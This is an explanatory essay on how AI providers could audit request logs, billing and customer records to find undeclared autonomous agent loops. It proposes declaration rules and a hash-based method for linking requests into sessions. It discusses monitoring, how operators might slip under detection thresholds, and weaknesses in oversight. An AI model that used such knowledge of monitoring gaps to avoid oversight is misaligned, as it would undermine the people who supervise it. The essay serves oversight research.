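# Auditing AI usage and deployment records for undeclared autonomous agents

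## How a tool model becomes an agent, and who can see it happen

A language model takes in text and returns text. It works as a tool when a person reads the reply and decides what to do with it. It becomes the core of an agent when a program reads the reply, carries out the action it specifies, sends the result back and repeats. Some researchers want law to favour tools and to forbid, license or penalise certain agents. Any such rule creates a practical problem for the company that serves the model (the provider), because its customers (the operators) build their own programs around the model, and some may run agents they were supposed to report but did not.

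Auditing for these undeclared agents is still a proposal, but its parts already exist. Providers keep request logs, bill by usage, check who their customers are and suspend accounts for abuse. Most of the evidence on how well these practices work comes from enforcing other rules, such as those against fraud or hacking, and only partly applies to undeclared agents.

### Tools, agents and the proposals to separate them

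Published definitions distinguish tools from agents in slightly different ways. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, calls language models "copilots" that produce content on request, and agents "autopilots" that act towards a goal on a user's behalf. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more of it the more directly it acts in the world, the longer the horizon of its goals, and the less a human intervenes or spells out the steps. The paper does not count foundation models, the large general-purpose models underneath most AI products, as agents in themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a definition that suits measurement, in which an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages.

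These definitions can disagree about the same product. A coding assistant that waits for a person to approve every command is an agent on Anthropic's definition and rather close to a tool on Chan and colleagues' scale. It helps to keep the model and the program apart. A *tool model* is a model that a provider offers for answering single requests, with a person deciding what to do with each answer. An *agent loop* is a program that calls a model, carries out the action the model chooses, returns the result to the model and repeats. (Which loops an operator should have to declare, given how much human approval some of them contain, is a matter for the wording of the rule.)

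The case for tool models rests on the risk that people lose control of capable systems that pursue their own goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One component generates theories that account for the observed data. Another takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. The paper divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose this risk. They therefore keep the intelligence, limit the affordances to outputting probabilities, and try to train the system so that no goals arise. The system would also retain nothing between queries.

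Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could deliberately or accidentally undo this by writing a program that repeatedly queries the system about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, executes the answer with outside software, and feeds the new observations into the next query. In terms of the three pillars, the program supplies what the designers removed. The query contains the goal, the outside software provides the affordances, and the growing record of observations substitutes for memory.

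They propose a technical guardrail in which a second copy of the system estimates the probability that a question or an answer will lead to harm, and withholds the answer if that probability is above a threshold. They add that technical measures alone will not be enough, and that legislation and treaties are also needed. The guardrail tests for harm, but most loops do harmless things. A program that reorders office supplies all night without supervision would presumably pass every check, so enforcing a rule that requires operators to report their loops would take another way to find them.

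*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes using liability and licensing to keep out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anyone who creates or operates such a system would face strict liability (responsibility for harm without proof of fault), and each responsible party could be held liable for all of the harm. Developers could qualify for a "safe harbour" of ordinary fault-based liability by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive (mainly providing information and leaving the actions to the user). Aguirre would not ban all agents, and neither would Bengio and colleagues, who accept that narrow agents might be safe to run. But both proposals give a provider good reason to present its model as a tool.

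Like Bengio and colleagues, Aguirre is not confident that a tool will stay a tool. In a footnote, he concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can "easily" turn autonomous. As partial remedies, he suggests deliberately training models to plan poorly or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Elsewhere he notes that wrappers, which are programs built around a model, can already turn language models into agents. He gives a 90% chance that human-level agency will come from combining current methods with other known techniques, rather than from scaling alone or new inventions.

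The web version of *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, sets two conditions for "meaningful human control". First, people must be centrally involved and must not delegate key decisions to the system. Second, any remaining autonomy must come with a guarantee, stated as a probability with a reason to believe it. The first condition concerns what people do with a system after they have bought access to it, so no test of the model before sale can show whether they meet it.

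### One agent loop, request by request

An invented but ordinary case shows which part of a system makes it autonomous. An operator's nightly backup keeps failing, and an engineer writes a short program to deal with it. This kind of program, called a *harness*, calls the model in a loop, holds the tools and assembles each request. It reaches the model through the provider's API, the interface programs use to send requests and receive replies.

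The harness sends its first request early in the morning. The request contains standing instructions, the goal (find out why the backup failed and fix it) and descriptions of two tools, one that runs commands on the server and one that sends email. It totals 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process and providers bill for. The model replies with a *tool call*, an instruction to the harness, in this case to print the last lines of the backup log. The model has no access to the log, so the harness runs the command, and the output shows that the disk is full.

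The second request repeats the first and adds the model's reply and the lines from the log, for 2,500 tokens in all. The model replies with a command that deletes archives more than ninety days old, and the harness executes it. The third request, now 3,000 tokens, adds that step and its result, and the model replies with a command to run the backup again. The fourth request, at 3,500 tokens, adds the successful result. The model replies that the job is finished and makes no tool call, so the harness ends the run, which took place while nobody at the company was awake.

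The model answered four requests, one at a time, as a tool model does, and did not open or delete any files itself. A few lines of the engineer's code made the harness act on each reply without asking anyone and continue until there were no more tool calls. If she had added a line that made the harness wait for her to approve each command, the system would have been much closer to a tool, but the text of the four requests could have been identical.

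Real coding agents follow the same pattern. *SMETRIC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to run the computer clusters that serve such agents, describes an agent sending the user's task as the first request, receiving a reply that calls for reading a file, and sending a second request with the file's contents appended. According to the paper, the provider serves each request through its standard API and "neither runs the agents nor sees their internal logic". The technique also works without the provider's help. Chan and colleagues give the example of AutoGPT, an early harness that took a high-level goal and had a model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 produce a chain of reasoning, plans, self-criticism and actions.

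Inspecting the model therefore cannot show whether anyone has deployed it as an agent. It can show what the model could do in a loop, but that can differ greatly from how people use it. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. When Anthropic measured how long its coding product Claude Code worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it, the median was about 45 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. The two measures are not directly comparable, since METR's describes task difficulty and Anthropic's describes elapsed time, but nobody could have worked out the second from the first. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product's design.

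A provider would also gain little by removing the special format for tool calls, because a harness can prompt the model in plain words for the next command and run whatever text comes back. The harness itself is more direct evidence. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code (the code that runs the agent), without running the agent on any task. This method examines the right evidence, but the operator holds the code, and an operator with an undeclared loop is unlikely to offer it.

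### Why each request repeats the history

The requests in the backup example repeat earlier content because these APIs are *stateless*, meaning that the model retains nothing of an exchange after it replies. If the fourth request had contained only the message that the backup succeeded, the model would have had no information about which backup it was or why it mattered. The harness has to supply the memory by sending everything again.

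The four requests total 11,000 input tokens, of which 7,500 (2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000), or 68%, repeat the previous request. In general, if request *i* has length *L*ᵢ and extends the one before it, the repeated share of that request is *L*ᵢ₋₁/*L*ᵢ, which approaches 1 as the history grows and each new step becomes small relative to it. Providers have a commercial reason to track this share, known as *prefix reuse*, because they can store the intermediate computation for an opening they have already processed and skip that work the next time. An auditor would be using the same measurement.

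Statelessness also means that a single request can reveal a lot about the task behind it. Wang and colleagues built a scheduler that works out how far a *session* (all the requests that belong to one task or conversation) has gone by counting the earlier messages inside the request, with no stored record of past traffic. When one request begins with the full text of another, the two probably belong to the same session. This overlap is the starting point for linking requests that arrive separately.

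The repetition alone does not distinguish a person typing from a harness reporting results, because an ordinary chat program also resends the history. Some harnesses periodically ask the model to summarise a long history and continue from the summary, which breaks the chain of matching text. The requests carry no session label, and as Wang and colleagues point out, intermediaries may hide where the requests came from. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had no reliable way to group its customers' API requests into sessions. It could do so for Claude Code, an agent it already knew about, because it had written the harness itself.

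### Who holds which record

A loop leaves different traces with different parties. Chan and colleagues observe that the provider, which they call the "deployer", can in principle see all of the model's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to keep them. The operators of the websites and services that an agent uses see only their own dealings with it. The table extends this comparison to the other parties in a typical deployment.

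| Party | Records it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Inputs and replies (unless a contract bars keeping them), times, token counts, bills, account details | Whether the harness carried out a tool call, whether a person approved it, who stands behind a reseller |
| Cloud host renting machines to the operator | The renter's identity, number of machines, hours of use, volume of network traffic | The content of requests and the purpose of the program |
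| Reseller or proxy service, passing on other people's requests through its own accounts | Which customer sent each request, and the payments | What the customer's program does with the reply |
| Operator | The harness code, its own logs, results of tool calls, approvals by staff | Very little, but it may log poorly or have reasons to withhold |
| Websites and services on which the agent acts | Logins, purchases, messages and other actions that reach them | The goal, the model in use, actions taken elsewhere, often the fact that an agent is involved |

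The provider's row matters most for an audit, but the limits in its right-hand column are a serious handicap. When Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Checks by hand showed that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But it also says that a person may review an agent's work downstream, where the provider cannot observe it, which would make the estimates too low. Anthropic also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were executed or simulated. The operator could have answered these questions from its own files.

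A cloud host knows less about any one loop but may notice when a great many are running. Chan and colleagues suggest that a host that spots a very large deployment of agents could ask the customer to prove it has oversight measures. This matters more when operators run a downloaded model on rented or private machines, because no model provider then holds any log.

Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure that would make agents in general more visible: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They offer these as options for further study and do not call for immediate adoption. Some of these measures are much more useful than others when applied to loops that an operator has failed to report.

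An *agent identifier* is a marker on an agent's outputs that shows an agent is involved. It could be as simple as an extra header on a request to a website, and it could point to a fuller "agent card" listing the agent's goals, tools, user and developer. An operator who is hiding a loop will not label it. Websites could refuse unlabelled agents, but Chan and colleagues concede that an agent may avoid the official interface and operate the site as a person would. I expect identifiers mainly to reward operators who declare their agents, by giving them access that others lack.

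*Real-time monitoring* checks activity as it happens and can do so without storing it. This matters for customers with *zero data retention*, a contract under which the provider does not keep their inputs and outputs after replying. Chan and colleagues think monitoring is best suited to breaches of clear rules, such as limits on permitted tools, because the system has to decide immediately. Monitoring can also detect loops, which only take shape over many requests. Because the API is stateless, the thirtieth request of a loop normally contains the tool calls that led up to it, and a monitor can count them when the request arrives. However, a monitor that stores nothing cannot compare today's traffic with last month's or one account with another.

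*Activity logs* are stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs. The provider and the services the agent uses can each keep them. Chan and colleagues value these logs chiefly for tracing an incident to its source, and an auditor, who also arrives after the event, would depend on them heavily. Fuller logs cost more to keep and analyse, and they expose more of the customer's business. Logs also have to be kept long enough for an auditor to see them. Under the "no-logging" terms that Google offered some customers at the time of the study, logs were kept for 72 hours, so a quarterly audit would have missed almost all of them.

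## What customers must declare, and how to check it against their records

Even with a full set of logs, an auditor needs to know what to look for, so a disclosure rule should refer to facts that the operator knows and that leave a trace, such as which tools a program has and whether a person approves its actions. A rule that told operators to declare their "agents" would not help much, because published definitions of the word differ, and an operator and an auditor could each cite one that supports their own reading.

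### Published definitions and autonomy scales

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, found no standard definition. It notes that OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A bot that handles refunds by a fixed script could meet the first description but not the second. A US Senate press release, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), uses an even broader definition, which includes systems that pursue a defined goal "autonomously or according to preestablished rules". Read literally, this covers a good deal of ordinary software.

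Autonomy scales replace the yes-or-no question with grades. They are older than language models: *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines from a distance. It also cites the levels of driving automation as proof that a scale can anchor regulation. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who name each level after the user's role:

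1. An *operator* directs the work and calls on the agent when needed.
2. A *collaborator* plans and works alongside it.
3. A *consultant* gives feedback while the agent plans and acts.
4. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off.
5. An *observer* can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to carry out intended actions. Agency depends heavily on the available tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. This distinction is useful for a declaration because an operator can report the tools and the supervision separately.

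The levels are harder to apply. A coding agent may draw up its own plan, as at level 3, yet need the user's approval for every action, as at level 1. Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, so supervision by a second model would count as user involvement. A rule about human control has to count only supervision by people. Their proposed test for an agent's level starts with no user involvement and adds more each round until the agent passes a success threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs, but an auditor wants to know how much supervision it gets.

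Two frameworks come closer, but they define level A3 differently. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a system at level A2 takes a consequential action only after the required human approval or an equivalent outside confirmation, while a system at A3 takes such actions alone within set limits. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades the autonomy that an organisation allows, regardless of what the system is capable of, and its A3 means supervised multi-step work that a person can interrupt and reverse. Two operators could therefore both write "A3" on a form, one for a supervised system and the other for an unsupervised one. It is safer for the form to ask for the underlying facts and let the auditor work out the level.

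### Five tests on five cases

Five hypothetical systems show how the possible tests perform. A retailer's program sends 20,000 product descriptions to a model for translation every night, one per request, and saves the results. A law firm's assistant answers staff questions by searching the firm's documents, which takes about six requests per question. A software team uses a coding agent and approves each action, while another team uses the same agent with automatic approval. A shop's customer-service bot looks up orders and issues refunds, usually within four requests.

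With a tool model, a person decides what to do with each answer. This holds for the coding agent when a person approves its actions, but not when approval is automatic, and it doesn't hold for the refund bot. Nobody reads the translations as they arrive, but there is no agent loop because the model chooses no actions and receives no results. The search assistant has a loop, because the model chooses the searches and receives the results, but it only produces an answer for a person to read. I would want a rule to cover the refund bot and the automatically approved coding agent, but not the other three. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

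| System | Uses tools | Over 20 requests unattended | Over 10 minutes unattended | Can change things outside the program | Broad range of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly translation | No | No, if each text is its own session | No, on the same condition | No, the model only returns text | No |
| Document search | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Coding, each action approved | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
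| Coding, automatic approval | Yes | On longer tasks | On the longest tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Refund bot | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

No single column gives the right answer for all five.

*Any tool use* is the easiest test to run on request logs, but it catches far too much. In the sample of tool calls from Anthropic's public API, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. An auditor would receive many declarations about harmless lookups. The test also misses any harness that takes its commands from plain text instead of the tool-call format.

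*The number of requests in an unattended run* is a closer measure of looping. It excludes the translation job if the auditor counts by session, but if the auditor counts by account, the job looks like a run of 20,000 requests. It also misses the refund bot and the backup program described earlier, which deleted archives on the second of its four requests. An operator can also shorten each run by dividing the work among sub-agents, which the first agent starts. Chan and colleagues point out a lack of methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, so the rule should require the operator to count sub-agents' requests as part of the same run.

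*Duration* has similar gaps and also depends on the speed of the hardware. Anthropic offered a mode of one model that produced output 2.5 times faster, which would bring some loops under a time limit without changing what they did. A slow test suite can stretch a run of five requests to an hour. On Anthropic's figures from early 2026, a 45-minute threshold would have caught fewer than one in a thousand of Claude Code's stretches of work.

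*Power to change things outside the program* is the only test in the table that flags the refund bot without also flagging document search. The auditor can apply it before anything has run, by reading the list of tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that reversibility depends on what the tool does and what a rollback would involve in practice, not on who authorised the action. The test's weakness is that it treats the two coding teams alike.

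*Breadth of tasks* matters to proposals such as Aguirre's, which treat narrow systems more leniently. It is hard to count, because one tool that runs commands on a server covers almost anything, while thirty tools for looking up orders cover very little. It is better to have customers describe breadth in the declaration than to use it as the trigger for making one.

### A rule with two triggers

Combining the power to change things with the absence of approval produces the wanted result. A longer-run trigger then picks up loops that only read. The rule might say:

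> An operator must declare any program that carries out actions chosen by a model and returns the results to the model, if the program's settings allow it to (a) change something outside itself without an authorised person's approval, or (b) make more than 20 requests in a row without input from an authorised person.

An authorised person is someone entitled to decide on the action in question. A traveller can approve a purchase made with his own money, but a customer asking for a refund cannot approve the refund. The definition also excludes a second model acting as approver. It matters for trigger (b) too, because a customer who keeps sending messages would otherwise reset the count each time. Anthropic had a related difficulty when classifying its traffic, because many transcripts contained text from a person who was not steering the model, such as a message the model was moderating.

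"Outside the program" needs a definition too. Databases, payments and emails should count, but temporary files that are deleted when the run ends should not. Web searches are harder to classify, because a program that looks up a page is only reading, but the address it requests can carry confidential data to whoever runs the site. I would exempt searches of the operator's own documents and treat unrestricted access to the web as the ability to change things outside the program.

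The rule refers to what the settings permit because users' habits change. Among new users of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. If a company truthfully declared in January that "staff approve every action", that declaration could be false by summer even if the company had installed nothing new. To stay exempt, the company would have to disable automatic approval centrally.

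Anthropic also found that its experienced users approved fewer actions individually than new users but interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of work against 5%. It takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making anything safer. One answer to this objection is that the rule here requires only a declaration, so a team that supervises by watching and interrupting can carry on once it has declared the agent. That answer is weaker if declaring brings a licence fee or strict liability, because operators would then have a reason to employ someone just to click "approve". Feng and colleagues already list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that ask for sign-off. To detect it, an auditor can ask for the approval log and check how long each decision took. A deployment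 whose log shows two hundred approvals at one second each should not qualify for the exemption.

The figure of 20 is arbitrary. A regulator would do better to base it on the measured distribution of unattended runs, and to expect some operators to build programs that stop at 19 to stay below the threshold.

### What the declaration contains

The table shows a declaration that the operator of the refund bot might file, with the records an auditor could compare it with.

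| Item | Example entry | Records to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Legal name, company number, and the employee who can stop the bot | Identity check, contract, name of the payer |
| Purpose | Answer questions about orders; refund faulty goods | Purpose given at sign-up; standing instructions in the requests |
| Tools | Order lookup; refunds; messages to customers | Tool descriptions in the requests; harness code |
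| Longest unattended run | 12 requests, after which the harness stops | Request logs; the limit set in the code |
| Human approval points | Staff approve refunds above £50 | Operator's approval log, with names and times |
| Accounts and keys | One account with two keys, one live and one for testing | Provider's list of keys; invoices; reseller's customer list |

A provider can confirm the operator's name and keys from its own files, and if it has kept the requests, it can usually read the tool descriptions in them. The approval points are the hardest to verify because approval may leave no trace in the requests, so the auditor has to rely on the operator's log or the harness code. The entry for the longest run should give a limit written into the code, since an operator's estimate of how long its loops usually last would be of little use when one gets stuck.

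Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, suggest data that governments could request about AI in use. They expect the companies that host models to supply total volumes and volumes by sector or region, and application developers to supply the intended use and the degree of tool use. Because the data is split this way, a declaration is necessary to give the developers' information to someone who can compare it with the hosts' volumes.

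The declaration also has to stay current. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, in which an outside body states the maximum level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate applies to one set of technical specifications and one environment, and a change to either, such as a new tool that can alter a database, can invalidate it. A similar rule would suit declarations. A new tool, a higher run limit or the removal of an approval point should require a new filing, but a reworded prompt probably should not. Switching to a newer model is a less clear case. Feng and colleagues would include it, but an operator who changes models every few months would spend a lot of time on forms, so a one-line notice may be enough.

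### Customer records and identity checks

Providers collect information about customers when they sell to them, but most of it was never meant to reveal agent loops. A *know-your-customer check* verifies who a customer is and what the service is for, as banks do. It can establish that a firm exists and who is responsible for it, but not how many programs the firm runs. Payment data show who pays and can link accounts that look unrelated, which matters when an operator uses fraudulent accounts. The purpose a customer states at sign-up is easy to collect, but the customer can easily make it up, and it goes out of date quickly.

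Under Anthropic's terms for Claude Code, subscribers log in with their own accounts, and the advertised limits of several subscription plans assume ordinary individual use. Developers who build products should use API keys and may not route requests through subscription accounts on behalf of their users. A company that offers Claude Code inside its own product may not pay for or resell the usage; each end user connects with their own credentials and receives the bill. If customers obey these terms, an auditor can trace a request from the key to the bill and then to a responsible party.

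The terms leave two gaps. A customer may install its API key for all of its authorised users, so one key can carry the requests of forty employees and an unattended server. A declaration rule could easily close this gap by requiring a separate key for each declared system. The other gap arises when a customer reaches the model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, because that company may then handle the billing. Where there is a reseller, only its agreement and customer list can show who is behind the traffic. Account tiers help a little, because a customer that asks for higher usage limits often has to explain why, and this explanation may be more recent than the purpose it gave at sign-up.

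Anthropic already restricts what customers do with agents by type of harm. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits, among other things, using them to track people's online activity without notice or consent. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* says that certain high-risk legal, financial and employment uses need safeguards such as a human in the loop. The requirement applies only where the model's outputs reach consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The list of high-risk uses also changes, and Southern (2026) reported in October, in *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*, that Anthropic had dropped automated publishing from it. None of these provisions requires a customer to report an ordinary agent loop, so a provider would need to add a clause to enforce a declaration rule.

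Identity checks at AI providers vary with the product. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its more advanced models through the API. Later that year Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, which made a customer's owners relevant as well as its name. Both measures concern who the customer is, and a verified customer can run an undeclared agent as easily as an unverified one, although the verified customer will be easier to find afterwards.

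Proposals for cloud companies have focused on customers' identities and the training of large models. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer duties for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber activity. A year later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement; the identity checks rested on an earlier order. Both proposals are poorly suited to finding agent loops, because a loop that calls somebody else's model needs so little computing power of its own that it could run on a laptop, far below any threshold designed to detect model training.

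### What the law required in 2026

The European Union's AI Act, the most developed law on the subject, classifies systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. It does not regulate agents as such. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act applies in part and is due to take full effect in 2028.

The duties closest to a declaration rule apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and other sensitive areas. These systems must record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must register most of these systems in an EU database. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.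 Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only bought itself time.

Even when these duties apply, they will cover agent loops poorly, because they depend on what a system is used for and not on whether it runs in a loop. A program that ranks job applications one at a time is high-risk even with no tools and no loop, while a coding agent that runs overnight deleting files generally is not. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that a business which repurposes a third party's system for a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider. An operator that wrapped a tool model in a loop to screen applicants would therefore have to log and register it from December 2027 because of that use.

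Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. The shop's customers must therefore be able to tell that the refund bot is AI, but the shop does not have to tell a regulator that the bot can pay out money unsupervised.

Financial law comes closer to a real declaration rule. The EU's MiFID II directive requires investment firms to notify their regulators if they engage in algorithmic trading and to keep records of it. The directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets the terms of orders with limited or no human intervention. A trading firm's agent loop could fall under this rule whether or not it contains a language model. This is an encouraging precedent for a test based on human approval, although it applies to firms that already hold a licence and have a supervisor who can inspect them.

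Elsewhere, most activity concerns registers that would help honest operators prove what their agents are. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) describes a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents, with secure access to certain large online platforms. The proposed registry is for consumer agents that want access to those platforms, so the owner of an agent that runs in a loop each night on a private server would gain nothing by joining.

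China issued its first national standard for connecting agents in June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it as a unified identity system intended partly to encourage adoption by businesses. Such a system helps agents recognise one another, but it does not by itself reveal a program that has no identity and only calls a model.

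Estonia's government has drafted a scheme that would link an "agent code" to a person in a shared register, so that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government narrowed the plan to exclude companies for now and to let each individual register only one agent at first. The IT company Cybernetica sent 11 pages of criticism, and its development manager, Arne Ansper, objected that registration would not make an agent secure without strong authentication and a means of signing. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline. The narrower scheme would be a poor model for audits, because companies run the agents that would matter most.

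*AI agents* (Neely, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Britain's data protection regulator gave the public six weeks to submit evidence on AI agents, to help it write guidance and a statutory code. The regulator has also made enquiries with several AI developers, and its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Existing data protection law therefore applies to a loop that handles personal data. An auditor applying that law would look for the data and the organisation responsible for them, and would find the loop only incidentally.

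For an ordinary commercial loop, then, a general duty to declare would have to come from the provider's contract or from new legislation.

### A worked reconciliation

In this invented example, a firm has declared a drafting aid for 40 staff, with no tools and a person reading every draft. Its API keys are used to make 60,000 requests a day, around the clock, or 1,500 per person. If staff made all of these requests in an eight-hour day, each employee would be sending one every 19 seconds without a break. If all 40 were busy enough to produce 30 drafts a day, at five requests per draft, the auditor would expect 6,000 requests a day, a tenth of the actual number.

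Before treating this large gap as evidence of an agent loop, the auditor should check whether the comparison itself is wrong. The firm may have grown to 400 people since it filed the declaration, which would make the figure per person an unremarkable 150. A faulty program may also be resending each request several times after an error. The auditor could settle both points in an afternoon with a recent contract and the error codes in the logs.

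The next question is who is sending the requests. Somebody may have stolen the firm's key, which a sudden start date and unfamiliar network addresses would suggest. The firm may also have put the key into a product for its own clients, in which case thousands of people could be sending the requests and dividing the total by the firm's 40 staff would be misleading. Sharing the key this way might breach the provider's terms on resale and would certainly make the declaration inaccurate, but it would not amount to a loop.

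After that, and not before, it is worth asking what kind of program could send so many requests. Some drafting aids send one at every pause in typing, so 1,500 per person per day is quite possible. A drafting aid cannot account for traffic at three in the morning unless some staff work in another time zone, but an overnight batch job can. Many firms summarise or index their documents while the office is closed, with one request per document. This is ordinary automation, like the translation job.

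Suppose the auditor splits the total by key:

- The first key sends 7,600 requests, nearly all in office hours, and the drafting aid explains them.
- The second sends 36,000 between eight in the evening and six in the morning. Each contains one document and no tool descriptions, and the firm produces the indexing program responsible.
- The third sends the remaining 16,400 at an even rate, day and night. These requests describe tools for running commands and sending email.

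The unexplained traffic has shrunk from 54,000 requests a day to 16,400, or 27% of the total. The firm should amend its declaration to mention the indexing, and explain the traffic on the third key. Human approval is unlikely to be the explanation, because someone would have to approve an action about every five seconds, all night. The traffic could still come from a test environment, where the commands run on a disposable machine and the emails are never delivered. The auditor may not be able to confirm that from request logs alone, and will probably have to ask the firm for the harness's configuration and examine the requests themselves for signs of a loop.

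This check depends on a noticeable difference in volume. A loop that made 300 requests a night would add 5% to the 6,000 the auditor expected, which is well within normal daily variation, and the four-request backup program would be too small to notice. A dishonest operator could also declare 400 staff, or describe the third key as batch processing. I therefore expect reconciliation to be best at finding large loops whose operators were careless with their declarations.

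## Linking separate requests into sessions

The 16,400 unexplained requests on the firm's third key could be 820 sessions of 20 requests each or 40 sessions of 410. Only the longer sessions would exceed the limit of 20 unattended requests in the rule above. Session length is probably the most informative number an auditor could have, but providers do not record it directly. They charge by the token and identify customers by key, and they can do both without knowing where one session ends and another begins.

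The number of earlier messages in a request shows how far its session had gone by then. But a session of 410 requests leaves 410 of these counts in the log, mixed with those from every other session on the same key, so the auditor has to group the requests by session to find the last one. The auditor also needs this grouping to measure how long a session ran, because the message history doesn't reliably record when each step happened.

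### Two providers, two answers

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed its customers' API traffic one tool call at a time because it could not reliably group requests into sessions. For the same reason, it did not try to infer how each of its thousands of customers had built their agents. Claude had the context around each call, but Anthropic could not follow how actions combined into longer sequences, which it could do for Claude Code.

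In a sample of individual tool calls, an agent that makes 200 calls per task is far more likely to appear than one that makes two. The share of agents with a human in the loop could therefore be quite different from the 73% of tool calls that appeared to have one. Anthropic describes privacy-preserving ways of linking requests as an important area for research across the industry.

Wang and colleagues needed to link requests into sessions for their scheduling study, and they describe their method in a short appendix. Their data covered two hours of traffic on two clusters of Bailian, Alibaba's model-serving platform. Both clusters were dedicated to a subscription coding product. The researchers reconstructed the sessions afterwards.

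The trace contains no text. It stores *hashes*, which are short codes computed from pieces of text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the text. The trace divides each request's input into blocks of 512 tokens and holds one hash per block. It also records the arrival time, an opaque user ID, the input and output lengths, what triggered the request, and the request's position in its session. Wang and colleagues link a request to an earlier one from the same user if it meets two conditions:

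1. Its position is exactly one higher.
2. Its sequence of hashes begins with the earlier request's whole sequence.

Linked requests form a chain, and each chain counts as one session.

Suppose the backup program from the earlier example runs on two servers under one account, and the provider receives these five requests. Each letter stands for the hash of a complete block, and leftover tokens at the end of a request are ignored.

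| Request | Time | Position | Input tokens | Block hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:00 | 1 | 2,000 | A B C |
| 2 | 02:00:03 | 1 | 2,000 | A B D |
| 3 | 02:00:08 | 2 | 2,500 | A B C E |
| 4 | 02:00:12 | 2 | 2,500 | A B D F |
| 5 | 02:00:19 | 3 | 3,000 | A B C E G |

All five requests begin with the hashes A B, because both servers use the same standing instructions and tool descriptions. Request 3 begins with A B C, so it follows request 1. Request 4 begins with A B D, so it follows request 2. Request 5 begins with the hashes of both request 1 and request 3, but it follows request 3 because only that request's sequence of hashes ends one position earlier. Requests 1, 3 and 5 therefore form one session, and requests 2 and 4 form another.

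The example works because the server's name falls inside the third block. If the shared instructions filled the first 1,536 tokens, both opening requests would read A B C, and request 3 could follow either one. An operator running hundreds of copies of one harness would produce many such ties, although they would usually disappear once the histories diverged. Smaller blocks or a hash at the end of every message would help.

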